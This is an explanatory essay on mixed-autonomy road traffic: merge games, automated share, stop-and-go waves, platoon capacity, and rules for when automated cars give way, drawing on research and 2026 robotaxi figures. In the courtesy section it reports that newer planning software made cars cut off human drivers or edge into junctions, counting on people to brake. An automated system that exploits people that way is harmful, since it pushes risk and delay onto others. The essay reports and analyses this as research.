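# How AI agents should behave where people are becoming a minority

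## What is mixed autonomy, and why study it on the road?

Mixed autonomy is a setting in which machines that act on their own share a space or resource with people acting for themselves. Road traffic is the best-studied case. For example, a person driving an ordinary car may have to join a motorway lane from a slip road while ten automated vehicles are going by. (In an automated vehicle, a machine makes the driving decisions, whether or not anyone is aboard.) The ten form a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that coordinate to follow one another closely. If they travel at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) with a time headway of 0.6 seconds, meaning that they pass the same point 0.6 seconds apart, their front bumpers are 18 metres apart. A car is about 5 metres long, which leaves a gap of about 13 metres between vehicles. The driver's car would fit with about 4 metres to spare at each end,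 but merging into that gap at that speed would be too dangerous, so the driver can join only if one of the machines makes room.

The odds would be better among human drivers, because people differ. If one driver in five lets others in, the chance that ten in a row refuse is about 11 per cent. But if ten cars run the same software and the first doesn't open a gap, the other nine probably won't either, because the engineer who set the rule for one car set it for all of them.

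A rule that self-driving cars always open a gap would delay their passengers and might teach human drivers to barge in, while a rule that they never open one would leave the merging driver stranded at the end of the slip road. Designers of AI agents (software that pursues goals and takes actions with little step-by-step human direction) face the same problem wherever agents come to do most of the acting, though differences between cars and software may limit how far an answer for cars applies to agents.

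### Who is in the minority

The automated share, written α, is the fraction of vehicles, or of participants generally, that are machines. With A automated vehicles and H human drivers on a road,

α = A / (A + H).

Once α passes one half, the people still driving are a human minority. If the vehicles mix at random, two neighbouring vehicles both have human drivers with probability (1 − α)². This probability is 81 per cent at α = 0.1, 25 per cent at α = 0.5 and 1 per cent at α = 0.9, so encounters between human drivers become rare much faster than human drivers do. Platoons change these figures because they group automated vehicles together. The share also depends on the place and time measured. A street beside a robotaxi depot may have a human minority at four in the morning even if α is close to zero across the city.

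"Human driver" here means a person driving for themselves, not a passenger in an automated vehicle. The distinction matters for any argument about fairness. Automated cars carry people too, so the minority is one of human drivers, not of human beings, and a car that gives way delays any passengers it is carrying. But some cars are empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the California regulator's figures to examine Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of the miles its cars drove in the state had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. On those miles, courtesy, meaning a machine's acceptance of some burden to spare a human one, takes time only from the company and from whoever is waiting for the car.

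People also stand behind the machines. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times that quarter, or about four times per hundred rides.

### A phase that hardly anyone had studied

Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, divided the spread of automated vehicles into four phases, in which roads have only human drivers, then mostly human drivers, then mostly automated vehicles, and finally only automated vehicles. Mixed autonomy covers the middle two phases. They found that the vast majority of research had focused on two extremes, either one automated car among many human drivers or a platoon on a highway with almost no human contact.

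The slip road is an example of what Di and Shi call "n AVs + 1 HV", many automated vehicles and one human-driven one. They found little research on it. Part of their explanation is that people will very likely drive differently once machines surround them, but nobody could tell how. This response to the machines is called behavioural adaptation. One hypothesis is moral hazard, where people become careless because they expect somebody else to absorb the risk, but Di and Shi noted that other hypotheses imply the opposite. There were too few automated vehicles on the road to test them.

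The same survey does list the mostly automated phase among those that transport engineers had worked on, but the engineers had modelled the flow of traffic. Their equations treat vehicles as particles or a fluid, and usually represent a machine as a human driver who reacts faster and sees farther. Such models can estimate congestion at a given α, but they don't describe how a person and a machine judge and respond to each other. Roboticists had modelled that interaction in detail, mostly with one or a few machines in human traffic. Nobody had done much to combine the two approaches.

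### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Researchers often treat a merge as a game between two players, in which each player's payoff depends on both players' choices. According to Di and Shi, the payoffs usually combine safety with speed of travel. Researchers estimate the human's payoff from recorded driving, but somebody has to choose the machine's. In what follows, a machine's payoff therefore stands for whatever its designers or fleet operator set it to pursue. A fleet operator is the company or controller that directs many automated vehicles towards one goal.

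The slip road is a game of chicken. The numbers below are only illustrative, and the human driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Machine gives way | Machine holds its place |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waits | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Driver pushes in | +1, −1 | −20, −20 |

The driver and the machine would each rather go first, but a collision is far worse for both than giving way. There are two stable outcomes, one in which the driver goes first and one in which the machine does, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one occurs. The driver's choice depends on p, the probability the driver assigns to the machine holding its place. Waiting is worth −p on average, and pushing in is worth (1 − p) − 20p. The two are equal at p = 1/20, so pushing in is better whenever the driver thinks the chance of a refusal is below 5 per cent. If a crash is worth −C, the threshold is 1/C, so a worse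 crash makes the driver more careful. But if a machine always gives way and drivers know it, p is zero, and pushing in is better however bad a crash would be. Drivers then have an incentive to exploit the machine, which means taking more from it than they would from a person because they expect it to give way.

The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. In one example, two drivers are on crossing roads at a jammed junction. Each can wait until the far side is clear, or enter at once and risk blocking the other's road.

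| | Other driver waits | Other driver enters |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Driver enters | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each earns one point more by entering, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other waits, 1 instead of 0 if the other enters). Both therefore enter and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Knowing in advance what the other will do settles a game of chicken, but it doesn't help here.

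Repetition can help. Suppose that after every meeting the two meet again with probability δ, and that each waits at every meeting until the other fails to wait, then never waits again. Waiting every time is worth 3/(1 − δ), while entering at the first meeting is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so waiting is better when δ is above one third. Strangers in a city rarely have close to that chance of meeting again. A robotaxi fleet might, since a driver who cuts off one of its cars today could meet the same software tomorrow, if the operator records such incidents and is allowed to act on them.

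The two games need different remedies. A convention is a shared way of solving a coordination problem that each person follows because the others do. Driving on the right is the standard example, since a driver who keeps left when everyone else keeps right is mainly a danger to themselves and soon stops. A convention about who goes first is enough to settle a game of chicken. A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to act, which others enforce with disapproval or sanctions. The jammed junction needs a norm because drivers gain by breaking the rule there, and only honking or a fine deters them.

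Many driving habits depend on both expectation and disapproval. Taking turns where two lanes merge works because everybody expects it, but drivers also get angry with those who jump the queue. A self-driving car can follow the convention by matching what most vehicles do, but if its software ignores horns, other drivers' anger has no effect on it unless complaints reach the operator and the operator cares.

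### Why traffic is a good place to look

Researchers can measure how people treat each other on the road, whereas they would have to ask people how considerate they are at a dinner party. For example, they can measure how pushy drivers are at a junction by looking at gap acceptance, the choice to enter a space between vehicles, and recording the smallest space each driver will take. Di and Shi describe two large American data sets. One gives the path of every vehicle along stretches of multi-lane highway. In the other, 3,400 participating vehicles logged speed, acceleration and position, with radar and four video views, during ordinary driving.

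The stakes are also higher than in laboratory studies, where participants play for points or small sums of money. A driver who misjudges a machine can crash into it. California requires robotaxi companies to report any contact, however minor, and Hubbard counts 201 Waymo collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles.

Some of the rules are also unwritten. A highway code sets out who has priority at a junction, but it gives much less guidance on how long a driver may hesitate before the one behind loses patience, or when refusing to let somebody in becomes rude. Machines have to cope with both written and unwritten rules, and they can fail at either. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into an active construction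 closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. Most human drivers who see a patrol car doing this realise that they should stay back.

### How many machines are on the road in 2026

Robotaxis are now in regular use in many cities. In October 2026, Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities. It planned to have 8,000 vehicles by the end of that year (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The company gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By mid-November, it put the number at more than half a million a week, Nusca writes. In China, the technology company Baidu runs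 a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, which had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter (杨 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

Robotaxis are still far from outnumbering human drivers. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has over 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. Mixed traffic is currently even harder to observe at fast merges than in cities, because Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides in all its markets after the California order and continued testing on freeways only with specialists behind the wheel.

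α has not risen from near zero past one half in any city, so there are no long-run data that follow the same roads through that change. Street data can only show how people treat autonomous cars while they are rare. People may be curious or cautious around a rare machine in ways that would wear off once every second car was autonomous. Claims about a human minority therefore have to rest on driving simulators, mathematical models and laboratory games.

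Those substitutes have known weaknesses. Di and Shi recommend driving simulators as a safe alternative to the road, but acknowledge that people may drive unrealistically in them and that a typical simulator tests one driver at a time. That suits the slip road, with its single human, better than a road where a tenth of the drivers are people who can watch and copy one another. Laboratory games allow many participants at once, but they reduce driving to a few choices with small sums of money at stake. Academic modellers also have to guess how companies program their cars to deal with other road users, because the companies don't disclose it.

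In a computer simulation, a researcher can set α to any value, so much of what people believe about mostly automated roads comes from simulations. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) criticizes popular platforms for moving the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replaying recorded trips, which misses much of the variety and adaptation in real driving. The recordings come from roads where people are the large majority. A replayed car also follows its recorded path whatever the automated car beside it does, so its driver can't learn to barge in.

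## How does traffic change as the automated share rises?

A few automated vehicles can smooth the traffic around them, but they hardly increase the number of vehicles a road can carry. Most of that increase comes when few human drivers are left. The case for adding another automated vehicle and the burden each human driver places on everyone else are therefore quite different at an automated share of 3% than at 90%.

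### Stop-and-go waves

Drivers on a busy motorway often slow to a crawl and speed up again without passing an accident or roadworks. This is called a stop-and-go wave. It starts when one driver brakes slightly, perhaps because somebody changed lanes. The driver behind reacts a moment late and has to brake a little harder, and so does the next. The slowdown grows as it travels backwards through the traffic.

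Suppose one driver slows by 2 km/h and each following driver slows by 5 per cent more than the one ahead. The fiftieth driver back slows by 2 × 1.05⁵⁰, or about 23 km/h, and the eightieth by 99 km/h, which on most motorways means almost stopping. If an automated car in the line passes on only half the slowdown, the wave takes about 14 more cars to grow back to its old size. Real waves don't grow this steadily, but the arithmetic explains why one smoothly driven car helps and why the benefit fades behind it.

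The car does this by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead and leaving a gap in front. The gap widens when the vehicle ahead speeds up and shrinks when it brakes, so the car itself needs to do little of either. This helps other drivers, and the car still covers the same distance in the same time. On a road with several lanes, though, other drivers are more likely to cut into a wide gap.

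In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on a single-lane ring 260 metres round. Japanese researchers had already shown that waves form on such a ring without a bottleneck or lane changes. Stern and colleagues put 21 or 22 cars on theirs, and a wave appeared within three minutes in every run. One car could control its own speed while a person steered. Stern's team told the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves.

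They did three runs. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period of control.

| Run | Who or what controlled the one car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software, with a target speed from an observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| B | A trained person, with a target speed from an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
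| C | Software that estimated the target speed itself | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

In run A, hard braking fell from 8.58 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.12. This depended on setting the car's target speed to 7.5 metres a second. At 8 metres a second the car was slightly faster than the traffic around it, so it had to keep braking, and a traffic wave returned. In run B a person did the same job, but less well. Human drivers have little reason to drive this way, because most of the benefit goes to the people behind them. Smoother traffic doesn't always let more vehicles through. In run C traffic became much smoother, but the number of vehicles getting through fell slightly.

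A ring also makes one automated car look more effective than it would be on a motorway, because the car meets the same wave on every lap. If each human driver amplifies a slowdown by 5 per cent, twenty of them multiply it by about 2.65 in a lap. The wave dies out if the automated car passes on less than 38 per cent of it. On a motorway, the wave moves on to the drivers behind and never returns to that car.

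### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a November 2022 test in which 100 partly automated cars joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. A person steered each car, and software controlled only its speed.

The control system had two layers. A central server estimated traffic speeds along the road from reports that the cars sent every second and commercial traffic data that arrived about three minutes late. It then sent each car a target speed. Software in each car chose a speed based on the target and the vehicle ahead. In the Nissans, the software set the speed by electronically pressing the cruise control buttons.

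The team trained the Nissans' software in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. The score counted average fuel use across the simulated vehicles, so the software did better if it helped the drivers behind it brake less. The team also prevented the software from setting a speed more than 15 mph below the car's recent average, partly so that other drivers would tolerate it.

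A hundred automated cars make up a small share of traffic on a road that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team tried to raise that share by driving the cars in loops. A single loop would have brought about 176 of them an hour to each set of traffic lights where they turned round. One of those sets normally handled 355 left turns an hour, and the team feared a long queue, so it split the fleet between two overlapping routes. It expected the automated cars to make up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic.

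A set of 276 overhead cameras tracked every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the road. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used the recordings to study one of the 100 cars on one morning. The variance of speed was 50 per cent lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres back, and oscillations reappeared at about 600 metres. Stern and colleagues used the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. On that measure the reduction is about 29 per cent, compared with 81 per cent in the best run on the ring.

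The cars behind might have met a calmer part of the jam anyway. The neighbouring lanes looked rougher in Hayat and colleagues' plot, which is evidence against that, but the plot still covers only one car on one morning. If the result holds in general, we can estimate how many such cars a road needs. At 25 metres of road per vehicle, which is plausible in dense traffic, 600 metres of one lane hold 24 vehicles. One smoothing car among them is a share of about 4 per cent, close to the one in 21 on the ring.

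For the whole fleet, Ameli and colleagues write only that early data suggest a small number of automated cars might moderate stop-and-go traffic. On a real motorway, there is no otherwise identical rush hour without the 100 cars to use as a comparison.

Traffic also doesn't necessarily get smoother as the automated share rises. Ameli and colleagues note that ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, amplifies traffic waves. A road full of cars with that software could have worse waves than one full of human drivers. Automated cars smooth traffic only if somebody designs them to, and the buyer gets only part of the benefit. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes connected cars that respond to the vehicles behind them as well as those in front. It argues that drivers would have less reason to overtake a car that takes their interests into account.

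### Platoons and the capacity of a lane

Smoothing helps a lane carry traffic close to its capacity, but raising that capacity requires vehicles to follow each other more closely. Capacity is the largest number of vehicles that can pass a point in an hour. It equals 3,600 divided by the average headway, which is the time in seconds between one vehicle passing the point and the next. If human drivers keep a headway of 1.8 seconds, the capacity is 2,000 vehicles an hour. If every vehicle were automated and kept a headway of 0.9 seconds, it would be 4,000.

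An automated car may be able to keep the short headway only behind another automated car. Behind a human driver, it has to detect braking with its own sensors and allow for surprises. Vehicles in a platoon can radio each other, so they can all start braking almost at once. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025) simulates a controller that doesn't use those messages. Even in a platoon of two, the second truck sped up and slowed down noticeably. In a platoon of eight, the controller couldn't maintain a safe distance from the seventh truck onwards, and trucks collided. Two other controllers kept both platoons stable.

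Suppose, then, that a vehicle keeps the short headway h_a if both it and the vehicle ahead are automated, and the long headway h_h in every other case. If the vehicles are in random order, the chance that both are automated is α × α, and the mean headway is

h = α²·h_a + (1 − α²)·h_h.

With h_a = 0.9 and h_h = 1.8, the average headway is 1.8 − 0.9α² seconds. Raising the automated share α from 0 to 0.1 increases capacity by only about 10 vehicles an hour, from 2,000 to 2,010. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds about 639, taking capacity from 3,361 to 4,000.

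The first automated cars add little road capacity because nearly all of them follow a human driver and can't use their short headway. The last human driver adds 0.9 seconds to both their own headway and that of the automated car behind them, so replacing that driver with a machine frees 1.8 seconds, enough for two more automated vehicles. Over the last tenth of drivers replaced, each replacement makes room for an average of 1.9 extra vehicles, compared with about 0.05 over the first tenth.

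The remaining human drivers drive as well as before and keep the same headway, but that headway delays other people more because the vehicles around them have changed. Anyone who wants to move more vehicles along the road therefore has the strongest reason to remove human drivers when the fewest are left.

### If automated vehicles cluster

The order of vehicles needn't be random. Automated vehicles could look for each other and form platoons, or a road authority could reserve a lane for them. Let p be the chance that an automated vehicle has another automated vehicle directly ahead. The mean headway is then

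h = h_h − α·p·(h_h − h_a).

If vehicles are in random order, p equals α, which gives the earlier formula. If automated vehicles travel in long platoons, p is close to 1, because only the first vehicle of each platoon follows a human driver. The mean headway is then nearly linear in α. *The Green Choice* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2019) uses such a linear form in its model of road capacity. The paper points out that the linear form also applies if automated cars can follow human drivers as closely as they follow each other.

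| Automated share α | Capacity in random order | Capacity in long platoons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,010 | 2,105 |
| 0.5 | 2,286 | 2,667 |
| 0.9 | 3,361 | 3,636 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

When automated vehicles are clustered, replacing the last tenth of drivers adds about 364 vehicles an hour instead of 639, and each driver replaced makes room for one extra vehicle instead of 1.9. The last tenth still adds more than the first because, although every replacement saves the same 0.9 seconds, the time saved fits more vehicles when headways are short. So an operator or road authority that groups automated vehicles together gets much of the extra capacity while people are still driving, and has less to gain from removing human drivers.

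These numbers depend on the headways, and cars on sale today leave longer gaps than the example assumes. The cruise control of the Nissans in Tennessee offered time gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Suppose automated cars keep 0.9 seconds behind each other but 2.0 seconds behind a human driver, while human drivers still keep 1.8. If the vehicles are in random order, the first automated cars reduce capacity slightly, and it doesn't return to 2,000 vehicles an hour until the automated share, α, reaches about 18 per cent.

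The formula also assumes that human drivers don't change their headways, though several simulator studies have found that people follow more closely near a platoon. It further assumes that traffic is steady and that nobody enters or leaves the lane. More capacity doesn't guarantee shorter journeys, either. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing some human drivers with machines increased the average delay across a road network, because people chose the routes quickest for themselves.

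Nobody has measured this curve on a public road. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) attributes the difficulty to field tests that use only a handful of vehicles, too few to generalise safely to a whole traffic stream. A test on Interstate 24 was much larger, with a hundred cars, but at a share of 3 per cent the formula predicts a gain of about one vehicle an hour when automated cars are randomly mixed into traffic. No camera system could distinguish that gain from ordinary variation.

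### Joining a platoon

At 30 metres a second, a headway of 0.9 seconds leaves a 22-metre gap between cars, and a driver joining from a slip road has to merge into one of those gaps.

*Safety and experience of other drivers while interacting with automated vehicle platoons* (2021) reports a simulator study in which 16 drivers merged onto a highway beside a platoon of automated cars with gaps of 15, 22.5, 30 or 42.5 metres. Drivers found the encounters mentally demanding, unsafe and uncomfortable. With the two larger gaps, they had a better experience, cut in more often and crashed less. Sixteen drivers are too few to estimate a crash rate precisely, but one would expect larger gaps to reduce crashes.

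Drivers also commonly expected the platoon to adjust so that they could merge smoothly, as considerate human drivers might, and they wanted more information about what it was going to do. The researchers suggest that a short gap or an external display could show drivers that the platoon is meant to "stay together", which might stop them from cutting in. To let people in safely and pleasantly, the researchers suggest gaps of more than 22.5 metres.

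The capacity of 4,000 vehicles an hour thus depends on gaps of about the size that gave these drivers trouble. At 30 metres a second, widening every gap from 22.5 to 30 metres would lower the capacity of a fully automated lane from about 3,930 vehicles an hour to 3,090. That loss of about 840 is larger than the gain from replacing the last tenth of human drivers in random order. Opening a single gap when a driver needs it would reduce capacity far less, since only the vehicles just behind have to drop back. But the platoon would then have to detect the driver and give way, which isn't necessary if the gaps are always wide.

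### Overtaking a platoon

Short gaps between the trucks in a platoon are mostly an advantage for a driver who wants to overtake it. *Overtaking automated truck platoons* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study that 35 of 38 recruits finished. Participants drove on a simulated Chinese motorway with two lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 120 km/h. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had half an hour to catch a train, but told them that they didn't have to overtake. The platoons had three or five trucks and travelled at 80 or 100 km/h, with gaps of 5 or 25 metres between trucks. In half of the ordinary trials, another car was ahead in the overtaking lane.

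Drivers completed 96.1 per cent of overtakes when the trucks in a platoon were 5 metres apart and 92.1 per cent when they were 25 metres apart. The average overtake took 32.0 seconds with the short gap and 38.3 with the long one. The simplest explanation is that wider gaps make the platoon longer. Five trucks stretch over 85 metres with the short gap and 165 with the long one. A driver at 120 km/h gains 5.6 metres a second on a platoon at 100 km/h, so the extra 80 metres take about 14 seconds to pass.

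The difference in completed overtakes is weaker evidence than the difference in time. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the test treated every attempt as independent even though the same 35 people made all of them. Platoon speed had a larger effect. Drivers completed 97.9 per cent of overtakes at 80 km/h and 90.4 per cent at 100 km/h. Their average speed exceeded the limit in about 30 per cent of cases when the platoon travelled at 80 km/h and about 44 per cent when it travelled at 100 km/h. Lin and colleagues recommend a limit below 100 km/h for truck platoons.

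The short gap also had drawbacks. In four further trials, the car ahead braked hard while the driver was beside the middle of the platoon. Drivers took 2.25 seconds to respond when the trucks were 5 metres apart and 1.75 seconds when they were 25 metres apart. Lin and colleagues suspect that trucks so close together are an unusual sight and draw attention away from the road ahead. There were two crashes with the short gap and three with the long one, too few to show whether the gap affected crash risk. Drivers also steered slightly more sharply when changing lanes around the tighter platoons.

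No single gap between the trucks in a platoon suits everyone. At 80 km/h, trucks 13 metres long with 5 metres between them have a headway of about 0.8 seconds. They are quick to pass, but a driver in the overtaking lane who needs the next exit can't cross between them. At 25 metres the headway is 1.7 seconds, almost the 1.8 seconds assumed for human drivers, so most of the gain in capacity is lost. A platoon could close up between junctions and spread out near slip roads, but the stretches where it spreads out would then limit how much through traffic the whole road could carry.

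## When should a machine give way to a person?

A platoon that opens a gap only when a driver needs one keeps most of its capacity, but its software needs a rule for when to open the gap. Engineers usually put such rules in the car's cost function, a formula that scores each possible manoeuvre on factors such as danger, delay and discomfort. The car takes the manoeuvre with the lowest score. If the formula leaves out the effects on other road users, the car gives way almost only to avoid a crash.

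### Courtesy as a cost

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, saw this become a problem as planning software improved. Older programs predicted where people would drive and kept out of their way. Newer ones also predicted how people would react to the car, and some cars began to cut people off or edge into junctions to go first, since a driver who sees a car pulling out will usually brake. Sun and colleagues proposed adding the driver's trouble to the car's score:

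C = C_self + λ · max(0, C_human − C_baseline)

C_self is the car's own cost, C_human is the human driver's cost given what the car does, and C_baseline is what the driver's cost would have been in some comparison case. λ is the weight given to courtesy. Suppose cutting in saves the car 4 seconds and delays the driver behind it by 2 seconds more than the baseline. The car cuts in if λ is below 2 and waits if λ is above 2.

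Subtracting a baseline means the car isn't penalized for inconvenience it didn't cause, such as a jam further up the road. It also gets no credit for making the driver better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this with the psychological finding that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

The choice of baseline can determine who goes first. Sun and colleagues simulated a human driver turning right onto a road while an automated car approached from the left. They compared the driver's inconvenience with three imaginary cases. The driver could turn at once if the automated car was absent or did everything it could to help, but had to slow down if the car carried on as before. With either of the first two cases as the baseline, the car braked and let the driver go. With the third, the car went first, because the driver's delay was already in the baseline and so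 didn't count against the car.

In the slip-road case, the carry-on baseline would give the platoon no courtesy penalty for holding formation, however high λ is, because the driver would have had to wait for it anyway. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had set courtesy to the maximum, even if its platoons never let anybody in.

In Sun and colleagues' lane-change simulations, a higher λ made the car leave a bigger gap when it moved in front of a driver, or wait and move in behind. Sun and colleagues also tested whether real drivers behave as if they had a courtesy term, using 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted one formula with the term and one without it to 100 of the lane changes, then used both to predict the other 53. The formula with the term predicted the real paths more accurately. So drivers probably accept some inconvenience to spare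 each other trouble, though Sun and colleagues doubt that a car should just copy the human value of λ. They suggest a higher one, particularly for cars with no passengers.

Sun and colleagues' car was courteous to only one person at a time. In one simulation, it reversed to block the vehicle behind it so that the favoured driver could pass undisturbed. The formula did not include the blocked vehicle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical on a real road, and that being courteous to everybody at once is hard.

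### Social value orientation

Psychologists have an older way to describe how much people care about each other's outcomes. Social value orientation is an angle θ that sets the weight of each payoff:

U = cos θ · (own payoff) + sin θ · (other's payoff)

At 0° only one's own payoff counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other's counts. At −45° the actor is competitive and gains from the other's loss. A driver with a positive angle θ gives way when tan θ is larger than their own loss divided by the other's gain. If giving way delays the driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 15, any angle above 7.6° is enough.

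The angle and the courtesy formula rank the car's options in the same order if λ = tan θ and the human driver is worse off than the baseline. Once the driver is no worse off than the baseline, the courtesy term has no effect, but a positive angle still gives weight to further improvements for the driver.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used the angle to predict what drivers would do. Their program tried several angles for each driver, predicted a path for each angle, and kept the angle whose path best matched the driver's movements. They tested it on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. Compared with a model that ignored interaction between drivers, a model in which drivers reacted to each other but cared only about themselves reduced the prediction error by 5 per cent. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18 per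 cent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 per cent.

It helps if a machine keeps updating its prediction of what a person will do, because people change their minds within seconds. In one merge, a driver blocked the joining car, then dropped back to let it in, and then closed the gap again. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the drivers already in the lane, though that may have more to do with their lane ending than with the drivers themselves.

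A car that can estimate other drivers' angles can predict sooner which of them are likely to let it in. Designers choose the car's own angle separately, and Schwarting and colleagues suggest they could make it prosocial (about 45°) or vary it with the situation.

### Altruistic and self-interested cars

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2022) trained a group of automated cars to help another vehicle join a highway. They distinguished concern for other automated vehicles, which they call cooperation, from concern for human drivers, which they call sympathy. Their simulation had four automated cars, twenty simulated human drivers and a slip road that ended in a barrier. No vehicle could stop, so a driver who failed to merge crashed.

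Most human drivers' merges failed when the automated cars were designed to serve only their own interests, or only their own and each other's. According to the 2021 preprint of the paper, the failure rate fell to 12.2 per cent when the cars were designed to serve the human drivers' interests as well. One car usually slowed down and changed lanes to open a space, while the others sped up. When only that one car was altruistic, 74.4 per cent of merges failed.

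This affects how to apply the courtesy formula to a platoon. Toghi and colleagues designed the merge so that no car could make enough room alone. If each car compared the driver's outcome with what that car could have achieved by itself, the formula would penalize none of them for the failed merge. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all the cars under one controller as a single machine.

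Toghi and colleagues also considered the complaint that a whole line of vehicles slows down for one driver. In their simulation, both automated and human-driven vehicles travelled farther on average when the automated cars were altruistic than when they were selfish. However, the simulated drivers followed fairly simple rules, and the cars learned to help with merging because a successful merge earned them a bonus about ten times as large as their other rewards. The result is therefore better evidence that machines can coordinate a merge than that a general concern for others would lead them to do it.

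Away from merges, courtesy seems to improve traffic much less. Buckman (2023), in *Semi-Cooperative Planning in Mixed Human-Autonomous Environments*, simulated 24 vehicles on a highway and raised the share of prosocial vehicles from zero to 100 per cent. Average speed hardly changed. The small gains went mostly to faster drivers and to those who cared only about themselves, which gives people a reason to take advantage of courteous cars.

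Perhaps, then, machines don't need to be altruistic. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, asked whether automated vehicles that pursue only their own speed can still benefit everyone. They simulated a three-lane ring road one kilometre long, with four levels of traffic and automated shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The automated vehicles learned when to change lanes, and each was rewarded for its own speed, minus a penalty for each lane change. They could follow each other at 1 second but kept 1.25 seconds behind human drivers, so each could benefit from travelling with other automated vehicles.

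In a typical run with 75 per cent of vehicles automated, the machines gradually took over the left and middle lanes, and more of the human drivers moved to the right. The maximum traffic per lane rose by 90 to 130 vehicles an hour, depending on the automated share. Compared with runs using ordinary lane-changing software, average speed fell by at most 1 per cent for human drivers and 4 per cent for automated vehicles in any of the twelve scenarios. Chen and colleagues treat those losses as negligible and conclude that self-interest can serve everyone, though it would be more exact to say that neither group lost much speed.

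The paper also estimates that human drivers received 64.84 per cent of the benefit and automated vehicles 35.16 per cent. The benefit here is road space, and the split comes from fitting a bargaining model to the simulated speeds, so the figures don't mean that human drivers got two thirds of the time saved.

The results of the two simulations conflict less than they seem to. Sorting into lanes helps machines follow each other and also frees space for everyone else. At a merge, one vehicle has to lose time for another to gain it, and a self-interested platoon has no reason to give way. Chen and colleagues simulated a ring with no slip roads, so no vehicle on it ever needed another to give way.

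### Five rules for yielding

*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* (Jiang, Xie and Evans, 2023) compares five rules that a car could follow when another asks to move in front of it. All the vehicles were automated, so the study does not test how people respond to the rules. The examples in the table come from the paper, with speeds in metres per second.

| Rule | The car yields if | Example |
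|---|---|---|
| Egoism | its own loss of speed is below a set level | It would lose 3 and the level is 5, so it yields |
| Altruism | the other car's gain in speed is below a set level | The other would gain 6 and the level is 5, so it refuses |
| Local utilitarianism | the two cars' combined speed rises | The other gains 8 and it loses 6, so it yields |
| Local maximin | the lower of the two speeds rises | The lower speed goes from 3 to 7, so it yields |
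| Local egalitarianism | the two speeds end up closer to the average on the network | Speeds of 16 and 5 become 12 and 11, and the average is 15, so it yields |

The names are a little misleading. The "egoist" accepts a loss, and the "altruist" turns away the cars that would gain the most.

Jiang and colleagues ran each rule on a simulated freeway with roadworks and three stretches where joining and leaving traffic crossed. Local utilitarianism did best on speed, safety and fairness. They measured fairness by how evenly speed was spread. Local egalitarianism did badly in heavy traffic. When the average speed was low, letting a slow car speed up could take it further from the average, so other cars did not let it, and the average fell further.

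They also tried giving cars different levels of courtesy under the egoist and altruist rules. In about one or two runs out of ten, no car yielded. Their explanation is that a few very uncourteous cars let a queue build up, and the queued cars were then moving so slowly that even courteous cars would have had to slow down too much to let them in. The same could happen on a road shared by several companies if one programs its cars never to yield.

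Local utilitarianism is "local" because it counts only the car that would yield and the car it would yield to. On the slip road, a car would yield if it loses 2 seconds and saves a driver 15. Counting everyone in the platoon can change whether the car yields.
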